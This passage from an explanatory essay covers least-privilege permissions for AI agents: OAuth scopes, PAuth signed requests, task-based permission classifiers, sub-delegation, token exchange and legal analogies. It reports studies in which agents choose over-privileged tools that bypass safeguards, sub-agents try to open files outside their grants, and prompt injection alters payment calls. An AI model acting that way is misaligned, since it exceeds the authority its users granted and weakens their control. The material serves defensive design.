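Xu then asked six leading models, each from a different company, to choose among the grants. In the first experiment, every option was minimal, and the models were given only the permissions' names. They picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6%. All six chose the same grant in only about 40% of cases.

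When the models also saw how many operations each grant allowed, they picked the narrowest 79.9% of the time. Three now did so almost always, while the other three ranged from 53% to 77%. A wider grant wasn't necessarily the wrong choice, since it might reach fewer services or let the agent change less. But a host that lets a model request its own scopes should at least show it how many operations each grant allows.

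The second experiment mixed minimal grants with larger ones and told the models to choose the grant that added the least authority. Over 1,708 decisions, they chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, so they would have scored almost perfectly on a test that only checked for unnecessary permissions. Yet they chose the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time, and in 22.1% of decisions they chose a grant that another option matched or beat on all four measures. A preference for fewer changes over fewer services, or the reverse, can't explain those choices.

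A model's choice could also vary between attempts. When Xu repeated the question five times with some randomness in the output, a model gave the same answer all five times in about 74% of cases. A delegator who wants consistent permissions should fix the choice in the settings rather than leave it to the model each time.

The study's main weakness is that its tasks came from the companies' tables, not from observed office work. If most real agents do a few common things, such as reading a calendar, the share of tasks with no smallest grant could be much higher or lower than the study found. The models also chose from a list of grants that all worked, while a real agent has to find the right scopes itself and may ask for too little. Neither problem affects the examples, since anyone who needs that description of a BigQuery project has to choose between the same two grants.

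In a related test of requesting permissions in stages, Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of operations, each within one Google service, and took the narrowest available grant at every step. At least 98.8% of the sequences ended with a minimal grant for the whole job. So, at least on Google, an agent that gains permissions step by step needn't end up with more than the job requires, though it still holds them after the job is over.

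### Showing the choice to the person who approves it

Xu recommends showing the competing grants to whoever approves the request. An ordinary consent screen offers one set of scopes to accept or decline, so the employee doesn't learn that another set would have worked. For the BigQuery task, the screen could offer "can change data in BigQuery" and "can read from 27 services" side by side.

That gives people more to read, and few employees will want to compare grants each time an agent opens a file. The delegator can settle most cases with a written rule, such as "prefer the grant that changes less, unless it reaches personnel records". Software can apply the rule and ask a person only when the rule doesn't cover the case. The rule also records which risk the delegator chose to accept.

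Before giving the number of operations, the screen should show whoever writes the rule or approves the grant which powers on the default-deny list it contains, such as paying, deleting or creating credentials. In a count, the operation that deleted PocketOS's database is equal to one that lists web addresses. When choosing between two minimal grants, whether each can delete stored data will usually matter more than whether it allows 286 operations or 565.

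## Limiting a grant to a single task

Even a well-chosen scope usually covers more than one job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. With one common kind of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every project its user can open, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools.

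A delegator can avoid this problem by issuing a new grant for each task, but it is hard to decide how narrow each grant should be. An attacker can use any permissions the task doesn't need, and the agent can't finish the task if the grant leaves out permissions it does need.

### Authorising one exact call

The narrowest grant covers a single tool call and its details, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. A detailed OAuth request can state both, but only if somebody knows them in advance. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to check their Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from their Chase account. Nobody knows the payment amount until Citi reports the balance.

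Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system for such tasks called PAuth, in which the user's request is itself the grant. The user signs the text digitally so that the agent can't alter it, and each bank works out for itself which calls the request implies:

1. The agent passes the signed request to Citi and Chase.
2. Citi derives the call it should expect, which is a request for the balance. Chase derives a transfer from the user's bank account to the user's credit card, for a quarter of the balance that Citi reports, on condition that the balance is over $1,000.
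3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies that it is $1,200 and attaches a signed record linking that number to the user's card.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 to the card and includes Citi's record. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and divides 1,200 by 4. The result matches the amount requested, so Chase makes the payment.

Chase accepts a payment of amount *a* only if the recipient is the user's Citi card, *b* > 1,000 and *a* = *b*/4, where *b* is the balance signed by Citi. For a balance of $1,200, the agent can therefore pay the card $300. If prompt injection makes the agent request $301, or send the $300 to someone called John, the request doesn't meet these conditions, and Chase asks the user whether to make that particular payment.

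Sharma and colleagues use "slice" for the expected call and "envelope" for the signed record. To produce a slice, a language model at the bank translates the request into a short program, which the bank never runs. Ordinary software then extracts the parts that determine the bank's own calls and turns them into rules. The model receives the request and a description of the tools but no emails or web pages, so text planted in those can't influence it. If the model can't produce a valid program in three attempts, the bank authorises nothing in advance and refers every call to the user.

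The researchers compare PAuth to an escrow company, which handles the money in a house sale. The buyer signs one contract, and the company pays the inspector and the seller when the contract requires it. The company has no power to take more money from the buyer the following month. In the terms of power-of-attorney law, this is a special power, not a general one. An agent with a $500 spending limit could pay $499 when its user asked it to pay $100, but under PAuth the bank would query the payment.

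### What PAuth requires of the user

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on their AuthBench benchmark, which has 100 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They also made 634 altered calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth allowed all 100 tasks without asking the user anything and blocked all 634 altered calls. An OAuth scope for transfers would have allowed any altered call that changed only the amount or the recipient.

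The perfect score depends on the wording of the tasks. Most came from an older benchmark, and the researchers rewrote the vague ones. In one original task, the agent had to invite a new colleague to a messaging service and add her to "the necessary channels". The rewritten task included her name, her email address and the two channels. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question to the user.

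Also, "blocked" means only that PAuth asked the user for permission. A user who approves every request would let the altered calls through, a problem covered in the section on approval.

PAuth also assumes that the request is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully before signing. The researchers treat ambiguity as a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much even when a request is clear, but many real requests are unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of coding agent and model on tasks that left something out. The agents mostly guessed instead of failing, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Surapani and colleagues add that someone who manipulates the request before PAuth processes it could obtain a broader slice than the user intended.

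A user could easily miss the ambiguity in one of the AuthBench tasks. The user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The bank's rule finds the first incoming payment of 10.00 among the recent transactions and allows a refund to whoever sent it. If two people had each sent 10.00, the refund could go to the wrong one and still match the rule.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslated request will nearly always lead to an unnecessary question rather than a theft, because an attacker's call would have to match the mistaken rule exactly. This is convincing for attacks but less so for honest mistakes, since the agent and the bank may use similar models and misread a request in the same way.

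Each service also has to see the full text of the request, so a bank might learn about unrelated errands. Running each service's model costs only $0.002 to $0.038 per task. Adoption is a bigger obstacle because the services have to install the system. Until they do, an organisation can run the check in its own program that holds the OAuth tokens, much like the narrow tools described in the previous section.

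PAuth suits payments and bookings whose terms the user can state in advance. It works much less well for research or troubleshooting, because the next step depends on what the agent finds. For example, if a user asks the agent to email the third address in a contacts file, the mail service can't predict the address and has to ask the user.

### Predicting which permissions a task needs

A less exact method is to predict which ordinary permissions a task will need and withhold the rest. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 synthetic office tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label lists the fewest permissions it needs, out of fifteen. An agent's exposure is the sum of the points for its permissions: three for each of the four most dangerous, such as reading the database, two for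 each of the next eight, and one for each of the last three. An agent with all fifteen has an exposure of 31 points.

The system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it and a classifier predicts that the task needs it. The classifier is a small language model that reads the task description. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

Role limits alone removed only 27.9% of the exposure, because a department's role has to cover everything its staff might do. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%, but 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The classifier alone caused 21 of these failures, and the role limits caused the other two.

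The 84.4% figure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. The classifier alone left an average of 4.89 points of exposure per task, 0.53 from unnecessary permissions and 4.36 from permissions the tasks needed. Because of those needed permissions, even a perfect system could have removed at most about 86% of the exposure. The classifier was therefore very good at removing unnecessary permissions, and its main weakness was withholding necessary ones.

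Noyan also tested rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading an uploaded file and contacting an outside website. These rules were never triggered when they ran after the classifier. When they were the only protection besides the role limits, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but stopped between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Data analysts lost web access in 28 of their 90 tasks because their role also let them read uploaded files, although none of the 28 involved an uploaded file. Noyan concludes that software should apply such a rule only when an agent has used one of the two permissions and tries to use the other. This would have allowed all but one of the 57 tasks that the rules stopped, though nobody has yet tried it on a working agent.

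### Trading over-grants against under-grants

For each permission, the classifier gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the task needs it. The system grants the permission if the confidence reaches a threshold. A high threshold prevents over-grants but causes more under-grants.

Zhang and colleagues' formula, *u*/(*m* + *u*), gives a suitable threshold if *u* is the harm from an over-grant and *m* the harm from an under-grant. A delegator who considers an over-grant four times as bad as an under-grant should set the threshold at 0.8. If an over-grant is two-thirds as bad, the threshold should be 0.4. This assumes that the classifier's confidence figures are accurate, so that a task needs a permission in about 80% of the cases where the classifier gives 0.8.

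Granting an unneeded permission is worse when the permission is dangerous, so it makes sense to set higher confidence thresholds for riskier permissions. Noyan recommends 0.8 for the most dangerous permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the rest. A confidence of 0.7 would then be enough for a low-risk permission but not for reading the database. The table compares this setting with five others, for the small classifier and for Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given only six examples.

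| Thresholds (high / middle / low risk) | Small classifier: unneeded points per task | Small classifier: tasks missing a permission | Claude Haiku 4.5: unneeded points per task | Claude Haiku 4.5: tasks missing a permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 0.5 for all | 0.65 | 22% | 1.12 | 11% |
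| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 1.26 | 11% |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |

For the small classifier, the recommended setting beats a single threshold of 0.5 on both measures. Loosening the thresholds further soon stops being worthwhile. With Claude Haiku, the last loosening more than doubles unneeded exposure but saves only one more task in a hundred.

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a system fit for real use must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No setting met both conditions. The best improvement came from using a fixed list instead of the classifier to decide whether the agent could send external email. This reduced the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 18% and also raised precision.

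About a third of the remaining unneeded exposure came from reading the database, because a single permission covers both harmless and confidential records. Noyan argues that splitting that permission would now help more than a better classifier.

The results may not carry over to a real office. The tasks were synthetic, and the classifier had been trained on examples from the same six departments. Every test task was also legitimate. An attacker who can influence the description of a task could make the classifier grant too much, so the description should come directly from the user rather than from a document the agent has read.

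### Whether models know what they need

A delegator might prefer to let the agent request its own permissions. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Its benchmark, AuthBench, is unrelated to the PAuth benchmark of the same name. It has 120 tasks that a programmer might do by typing commands. The model sees the task and the computer's files, then writes a policy listing which files the agent may read, change or run.

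The leading models often left out access that the task required and granted access it didn't use, including to sensitive files. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous would therefore fix one kind of error and worsen the other. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either. Each became more consistent in its own kind of mistake, granting either too much access or too little.

Yan and colleagues had the model work through the task step by step and list everything it might need, then check each item and remove those it couldn't justify. This two-step method raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced the success rate of attacks on every model tested.

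Models also use powerful tools when weaker ones would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three had wider access, made more lasting changes or bypassed a safeguard. Six models used one of these three in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, was 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

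Many of these choices followed an error. The first call to each weaker tool failed for a reason unrelated to permissions, such as maintenance. A second call would have worked, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), which followed up on the same scenarios. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

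The measure is strict, because an agent that switches to a more powerful tool after two failures counts the same as one that starts with the most powerful tool. Many employees would also ask an administrator for help after two failures, but the administrator could refuse, whereas these agents already held the powerful tools. A delegator can prevent the switch by leaving such tools out of the grant and having the host retry failed calls automatically.

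Training can reduce the unnecessary use of powerful tools, but only if it targets that behaviour. When Yang and colleagues trained one small model to refuse harmful requests, its rate of unnecessary use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that rewarded choosing weaker tools cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained another small model on 1,500 tasks. In their own tests, the share of runs in which it did the job but exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. On the 544 scenarios, its rate barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. It fell to 38.1% only after training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on those scenarios. A delegator can't assume that a model trained to be careful in one setting will be careful in another, and Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks in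 place.

### What tight limits cost

Tight limits can also make agents worse at tasks they can still do. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict security policy. The policy removed administrator rights, allowed connections only to approved internet addresses and made most of the file system read-only.

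Every agent's task completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and every agent cost more to run, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completion rate but the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate fell 18 points and its cost rose the least. Removing administrator rights alone caused most of the drop in both agents' completion rates.

Seven of the 89 tasks had become impossible because they required something the policy forbade. Another 32 were still possible, but the standard solution no longer worked. Nobody told the agents about the policy, and they saw only ordinary error messages. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, and it rarely stopped early. Telling an agent what its limits are and how to ask for more permissions would probably help, although the study didn't test this.

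For a task that recurs, a delegator can find the necessary permissions by experiment. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this method to detect malicious instructions in the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Their software runs a task with every permission the file requests, then again with one permission removed. If the result passes the same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission. The software caught all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, and it cost an average of $0.22 per file.

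This method needs care when two permissions can replace each other, as with the competing scopes in the previous section. The task still works if either one is removed, so both look unnecessary, but it fails if both are removed. A delegator trimming a grant should therefore keep each unneeded permission out while testing the next.

Testing every task separately would be a lot of work. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) also argue that a separate set of tools for each task is too fine-grained to reuse or review easily. They instead group similar tasks into roles and run experiments to find which tools each role needs. Across 325 tasks, this reduced the number of tools per role by 78.3%, and the agents completed 78.2% of the tasks. When it is unclear which of two roles fits a task, the software grants only the tools both roles share and prompts the user about the rest. This happened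 in 6.8% of sessions.

These roles are narrower than the departmental ones in Noyan's study because each covers one kind of work rather than everyone in a department. They are a sensible compromise for routine jobs such as sorting support requests. For a large payment, authorising the exact call is worth the trouble.

### When legislatures write detailed laws

Legislatures face a similar choice between settling a policy in detail and leaving the details to officials. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. A detailed law takes legislators time and expertise to write, but an agency left to fill in the details may make choices that Congress dislikes. They examined major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992 and found that Congress gave agencies less discretion when the President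 came from the other party and more when the subject was complex.

In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan compared health care laws across US states and labour laws across parliamentary democracies. They measured a law's detail by its length, which is crude because a long law can still grant vague powers. Legislatures wrote longer laws when they disagreed with the executive and had the resources to do so. State legislatures with more professional, better-paid members were more able to turn their distrust into detailed rules. Legislatures needed less detail when they could control officials in other ways, such as by vetoing regulations.

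The same considerations apply to AI agents. A delegator has reason to write a more detailed grant when an agent reads emails from strangers, because prompt injection could make it act against the delegator's wishes. But the owner of a small business may lack the time or knowledge to write one, however little they trust the agent. Such owners depend on ready-made roles and on services that offer narrow permissions. A delegator who can reverse an agent's actions, as a legislature can veto a regulation, has less need to specify everything beforehand.

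The comparison doesn't hold for how often the grant can change. Parliament can't pass a new Act for every decision a ministry makes, so an Act has to cover cases nobody has thought of yet. A delegator can give an AI agent a new grant for every task, so they can start with a much narrower one than a legislature could.

Per-task grants still take work to specify in detail, though. Much of that work falls to the user, who has to word each request precisely, as the 29 vague tasks in the PAuth test show. Someone also has to set the standing limits within which the software issues these grants, such as the departmental roles and the confidence thresholds. Those limits apply to tasks nobody has thought of yet, so they need to be drafted as carefully as an enabling Act.

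## Passing authority on to others

Permissions granted for a single task can still spread if the AI agent divides up the work. An agent preparing a sales report might start two helpers, which programmers call sub-agents, one to read the figures and one to draw the charts, and give each some of its own permissions. Under an old legal rule, delegates may not share out their work in this way unless an exception applies.

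### A delegate may not delegate

Lawyers often quote the rule in Latin, *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate cannot delegate"). In *Catlin v. Bell*, an English case from 1815, a woman gave the master of a ship some hats to sell for her in the West Indies. He couldn't sell them there, so he sent them to someone in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed them. He may well have thought Caracas a better market, but the court ruled against him because the woman had trusted him personally with the sale and he had no right to hand the hats to anyone else.

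Joseph Story, a US Supreme Court justice who wrote a treatise on agency, gave the usual reason for the rule. A delegator chooses a delegate for their ability and honesty, and may not know the substitute or may not want them. The same reason applies to AI agents. A company may have tested one model before giving it access to customer records, but it learns little from those tests about a cheaper model that the first one starts.

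A delegate may pass authority on if the delegator expressly permits it, which the Utah Code requires for a power of attorney, or if doing so is customary in the trade. A delegate may also pass on ministerial acts, which are tasks that need no real judgment, such as delivering a signed contract.

A sub-agent that converts a document to another format has a simple task, much like a messenger delivering a contract. But the messenger can do little except deliver or lose the contract, while the sub-agent may follow instructions planted in the document. The delegator can let an agent pass on simple tasks freely, but should still limit what each sub-agent can access.

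### Officials who act for a minister

British ministers hold far more powers than they could use in person. In *Carltona Ltd v. Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, replied that government could not function if ministers had to attend to every such matter themselves. Under what is now called the Carltona principle, the law treats an official's decision as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. Since the power never leaves the minister in law, the principle is not an exception to the rule against sub-delegation.

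The principle has limits. In *R v. Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order detaining him without trial, but the court held that the Secretary of State had to consider the case personally, partly because of the legislation's wording and partly because the power was so serious.

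A delegator can draw a similar line by letting an agent delegate research and drafting but not payments, deletions or anything else on the default-deny list. The main agent usually has more information about what the user wants than a sub-agent does. Surapani and colleagues point out that the main agent may give a sub-agent only a partial description of the task, and that the sub-agent may then call a tool with a credential that doesn't identify the user.

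### Private bodies and the final decision

US courts apply a separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, when the government gives power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let large coal producers and miners agree on wages and hours that bound the rest of the industry. The Court objected that the producers could impose rules on their competitors.

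Congress then passed a new version, in which boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the challengers used the doctrine against the Universal Service Administrative Company, the private non-profit that helps calculate what telecommunications companies pay into the FCC's fund. The non-profit adds up the companies' revenue forecasts, estimates what the subsidy programmes will cost and sends the figures to the FCC. The FCC can revise the figures before it sets the percentage of revenue the companies must pay, and can change that percentage for 14 days after publishing it. The FCC also appoints the non-profit's board and approves its budget. If a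 rule is unclear, the non-profit has to ask the FCC what it means. The US Supreme Court found that the non-profit only gave advice and the FCC made every decision.

Consumers' Research objected that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. Justice Kagan answered that the legal test is whether a recommendation can take effect without the agency's approval, not how often the agency changes it. Officials who rarely change the figures may not be paying attention, but they may also have settled differences informally beforehand, or the rules may leave little to dispute. Kagan's answer is a good one on who holds the power, but it is less reassuring to a delegator who relies on the approval to catch mistakes, a problem discussed in the next section.

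Courts disagree about whether private bodies may act first and be reviewed later. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains, a private authority enforces national rules on horse racing, and the Federal Trade Commission can reverse its penalties. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this unlawful. The commission can't stop the authority from investigating or charging anyone, and penalties take effect at once unless someone suspends them. The Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to the same statute because the commission can review the authority's penalties and could make rules requiring the authority to get its permission in advance. By September 2026, parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to review the rulings.

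Whichever court is right about the statute, the Fifth Circuit's concern is the better guide for AI agents, because many of their actions are irreversible. A sub-agent that drafts an email for the main agent to check and send is like the FCC's administrator, while one that sends the email and reports afterwards is closer to the horse racing authority.

### Acting as someone or on their behalf

Software can pass on authority by impersonation or by delegation. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, illustrate the difference with a night club that gives each member a secret code. If you tell a friend your code, the club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut the friend out without changing your own code. They call this impersonation. With delegation, the friend would get a separate code that you could cancel and the club could trace.

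Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision is legally the minister's, but the department's files normally show which official made it. If an AI agent reuses its user's token, the log may show only the user.

OAuth's method for separating the two is token exchange, set out in a standard called RFC 8693. Drawing on the account in *AI Identity* (2026), an exchange for an agent and its sub-agent could work like this:

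1. The agent sends the authorization server the user's token and its own credential.
2. The server checks both and issues a new token, which names the user in one field and the agent, as the "actor", in another.
3. When the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent exchanges that token for another. The latest token names the sub-agent as the actor and records the first agent inside the same field.
4. The service that receives the token can log that the sub-agent acted for the agent, which acted for the user.

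Writers disagree about how much of this chain the new token records. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival system, states that the token has no record of the original chain. *HDP* (2026) and *Bounded Agents* (2026) both describe the nested record in step 3. The standard, RFC 8693, supports that record but doesn't require a server to create it, so *AIP*'s claim may be true of some systems but not of the standard. The standard also allows tokens that name only the user, so a delegator should check the tokens a server issues.

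Even a complete record of delegation does not restrict anyone's access, because under RFC 8693 services base access decisions on the user and the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only.

### Narrowing the grant at each step

Attenuation is the rule that each step in a chain of delegation may only narrow the grant. The new set of permissions must be a subset of the old one (*K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ), as it must when an agent changes its own permissions. For example, an agent that starts a helper to summarise a document shouldn't pass on its power to edit it. Surapani and colleagues describe attenuation as an idea shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

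Token exchange doesn't guarantee attenuation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that whoever makes the exchange asks for scopes and may receive more than an earlier agent in the chain held. Suppose a user can edit files but has given the main agent permission only to read them. A sub-agent could request edit permission, and a server that checked the request only against the user's own rights would grant it.

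A server can instead compare each request with the previous token. This works within one service, but *AI Identity* notes that services have no common vocabulary for scopes. If the sub-agent works in a different service, there may be no automatic way to check whether "tickets:edit" is narrower than "projects:write".

Some other tokens let their holder do the narrowing. *AIP* gives the example of macaroons, to which any holder can add restrictions without contacting the authorization server. The service creates a macaroon with a secret key *k* and an identifier *n*, and signs it using a function *H* that nobody can run backwards:

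*s*₀ = *H*(*k*, *n*)

An agent that wants to add the restriction *c*, such as "read only", calculates a new signature from the old one:

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*)

The first agent gives the sub-agent the restriction *c* and *s*₁ but not *s*₀. The sub-agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove *c* without *s*₀. The service knows *k*, so it can check the result by repeating the whole calculation. The weakness is that the first agent could choose not to add the restriction and pass on its own macaroon unchanged.

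Bucci and colleagues argue that banning sub-delegation altogether, as the old maxim does, backfires. In their example, Bob may read and update some data but may not delegate. He wants to run a program that only needs to read the data. Because he can't give the program permission only to read, he lets it use his password, which gives the program access to everything the password opens and makes its requests look like his.

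The argument is convincing for people and for agents that can read their own credentials. A ban is easier to enforce if the host program keeps the tokens and is the only program that can start sub-agents. But a host with that much control can also allow sub-delegation safely. When an agent with permissions *K* requests permissions *R* for a sub-agent, the host can grant only the overlap, *K* ∩ *R*, so the sub-agent can't receive any permission the agent lacks.

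### How much agents give their sub-agents

An agent that passes on all its authority still satisfies the attenuation rule. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely agents fit their grants to the work. Twelve models each managed a team of sub-agents through 41 scenarios in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The managing model could read only text and open only some of the files, so it had to create sub-agents to handle images, recordings and the other files. It chose which tools and files each sub-agent could use. Every scenario had at least eight folders, some irrelevant to the work.

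The researchers then measured how much of each grant the sub-agents used. Claude Fable 5 did best on files, with its sub-agents using an average of 49.2% of the files they could open. GLM-4.7-Flash did worst, at 11.7%. The models did better with tools. Sub-agents used between 67% and 80% of the tools they received from every model except GLM-4.7-Flash. Nearly all the models also avoided giving editing tools to sub-agents that only had to read. Xiong and colleagues found that the unused access didn't help the teams complete more tasks.

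These figures measure the files that sub-agents opened, which may differ from the files they needed. A manager looks precise if its sub-agent opens every file unnecessarily, and a sensible grant looks excessive if the sub-agent finds the answer in the first of three relevant files. A perfect score is therefore an unrealistic target, but this can hardly explain why GLM-4.7-Flash's sub-agents left almost nine in ten files unopened.

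Sub-agents also tried to open files outside their grants, and the software blocked them. It blocked about one attempt for every two sub-agents under GPT-5.5 and almost six per sub-agent under DeepSeek V4 Pro. The count doesn't distinguish sub-agents that needed a missing file from those that tried to open files they didn't need. These attempts show why software has to enforce the grant, since a sub-agent may ignore a limit even when the manager has set it correctly.

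Yan and colleagues found that single agents also grant too much and too little access when they write their own permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) attributes such errors partly to training. A record of a successful task shows which files an agent opened but not which it needed, so a model trained on these records learns little about which permissions to grant.

The study took that guidance from Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of work. A model turned each skill into a task and a step-by-step procedure that listed the tools and files for every step. It then carried out the procedure with sub-agents, and a second check removed runs with mistakes. The researchers trained smaller models on the remaining 2,871 runs, but left out the written procedures so that the models had to learn to work out the permissions themselves. The table shows the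 results for the larger of two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on Xiong and colleagues' scenarios. The last two rows show the results of training on the same amount of existing data on teamwork between agents (Chain-of-Agents) and on tool use (ToolMind).

| Extra training | Granted tools that sub-agents used | Granted files that sub-agents opened | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
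| Runs based on skills | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Chain-of-Agents | 55.2% | 22.4% | 48.1% |
| ToolMind | 42.3% | 24.1% | 46.5% |

Training on the skills improved both the permissions the model granted and the work. The other two kinds of training helped the model complete slightly more tasks but made it grant permissions more loosely. A delegator therefore shouldn't assume that a model that runs a team better is also more careful with permissions. Even after the best training, sub-agents didn't open about 40% of the files they were given access to.

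For recurring work, a delegator can avoid relying on the model's judgment by writing down the procedure. If the monthly sales report always needs one spreadsheet and a charting tool, the host can give the sub-agent exactly those.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Even when every grant is narrow, permissions can be dangerous in combination. Suppose a personnel agent can read salary records and write to a shared folder, and a client agent can read that folder and email people outside the company. Neither can leak salaries alone, but if the personnel agent saves a salary summary in the folder, the client agent can email it to a stranger. *Bounded Agents* describes the same gap within one token, which can permit reading documents and sending email without a rule against using the two together to send out confidential data.

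The personnel agent's reach is *A*(*F*₁), and the client agent's is *A*(*F*₂). The leak needs one operation from each set, so it is possible only with *A*(*F*₁) ∪ *A*(*F*₂). An administrator who reviewed the two grants separately would find nothing wrong with either.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes reviewing agents together. Two agents have a possible link if they can send each other messages, or if one can write something the other can read. The organisation then measures how far apart the agents' permissions are in its structure. If the smallest unit that contains two systems is *D* levels below the top, their distance is 2^−(2*D*+1), multiplied by a number from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Systems in different departments have only the whole company in common, so *D* is 0 and the distance is at least ½. For two systems in one department, *D* is 1 and the distance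 is at most ¼. The organisation investigates links whose distance is above a threshold it sets.

The method can flag the two agents in the example if they exchange messages, because it then compares everything each can do. But if they are linked only through the folder, it compares only what the first can write with what the second can read. These are the same folder, so the distance is zero and the review misses the leak. Parisel leaves such local links to ordinary permission checks, which would also miss it. The scale ranks two trivial systems in different departments above two highly confidential ones in the same department. The method may help an administrator sort through hundreds of agents, but it can't replace asking what a particular pair could do.

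The Supreme Court considered a similar argument about combinations in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Fifth Circuit had held that even if Congress could lawfully delegate to the FCC, and the FCC could lawfully rely on its administrator, the combination was unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit relied on *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down a double layer of job protection. The President could remove certain officials only for good cause, and those officials could remove members of an accounting board only for good cause. Even if each layer was acceptable alone, the two together left the President with almost no control over the board.

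Kagan rejected the comparison. Both layers of job protection limited the President's power to remove officials, so each made the other worse. One delegation rule stops agencies from legislating and the other stops private bodies from governing, so coming close to breaking one doesn't bring anyone closer to breaking the other. In *Sunshine Anthracite*, the Court had likewise considered the two objections separately, without considering them in combination.

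Her reasoning should apply to software, though her conclusion should not. If one agent can read salaries and another can email strangers, together they can leak the salaries, so each permission makes the other more dangerous. In this respect the permissions resemble the two layers of job protection rather than the two delegation rules. An administrator who approves each agent's permissions separately has therefore not shown that the team is safe.

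But banning every risky combination of permissions would stop too much legitimate work, as it did in Noyan's study. Noyan's remedy is to block one permission only after an agent has used the other, and this can also work across a team of agents. Once the client agent has opened a file from the personnel agent, the host can block the client agent's external emails until a person has looked at them.

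A delegator can find the combinations that need such a rule by listing the permissions of all the agents that can pass messages or files to one another, and asking whether a single agent should hold them all. The list should include powers to approve, because an agent that can't open the salary records may still be able to approve another agent's request to open them.

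## Approval, expiry and withdrawal

A narrow grant leaves room for bad decisions. An AI agent that may pay one supplier up to £200 can still pay for something nobody ordered. While a grant is in force, the delegator can require approval before certain acts, set an end date, or take the power back early. The UK Parliament has similar checks on ministers' regulations, but its records show that these checks rarely block one.

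### If Parliament does nothing

The Hansard Society's *Delegated Legislation* describes four main procedures for regulations. The table shows what happens under each if neither House acts.

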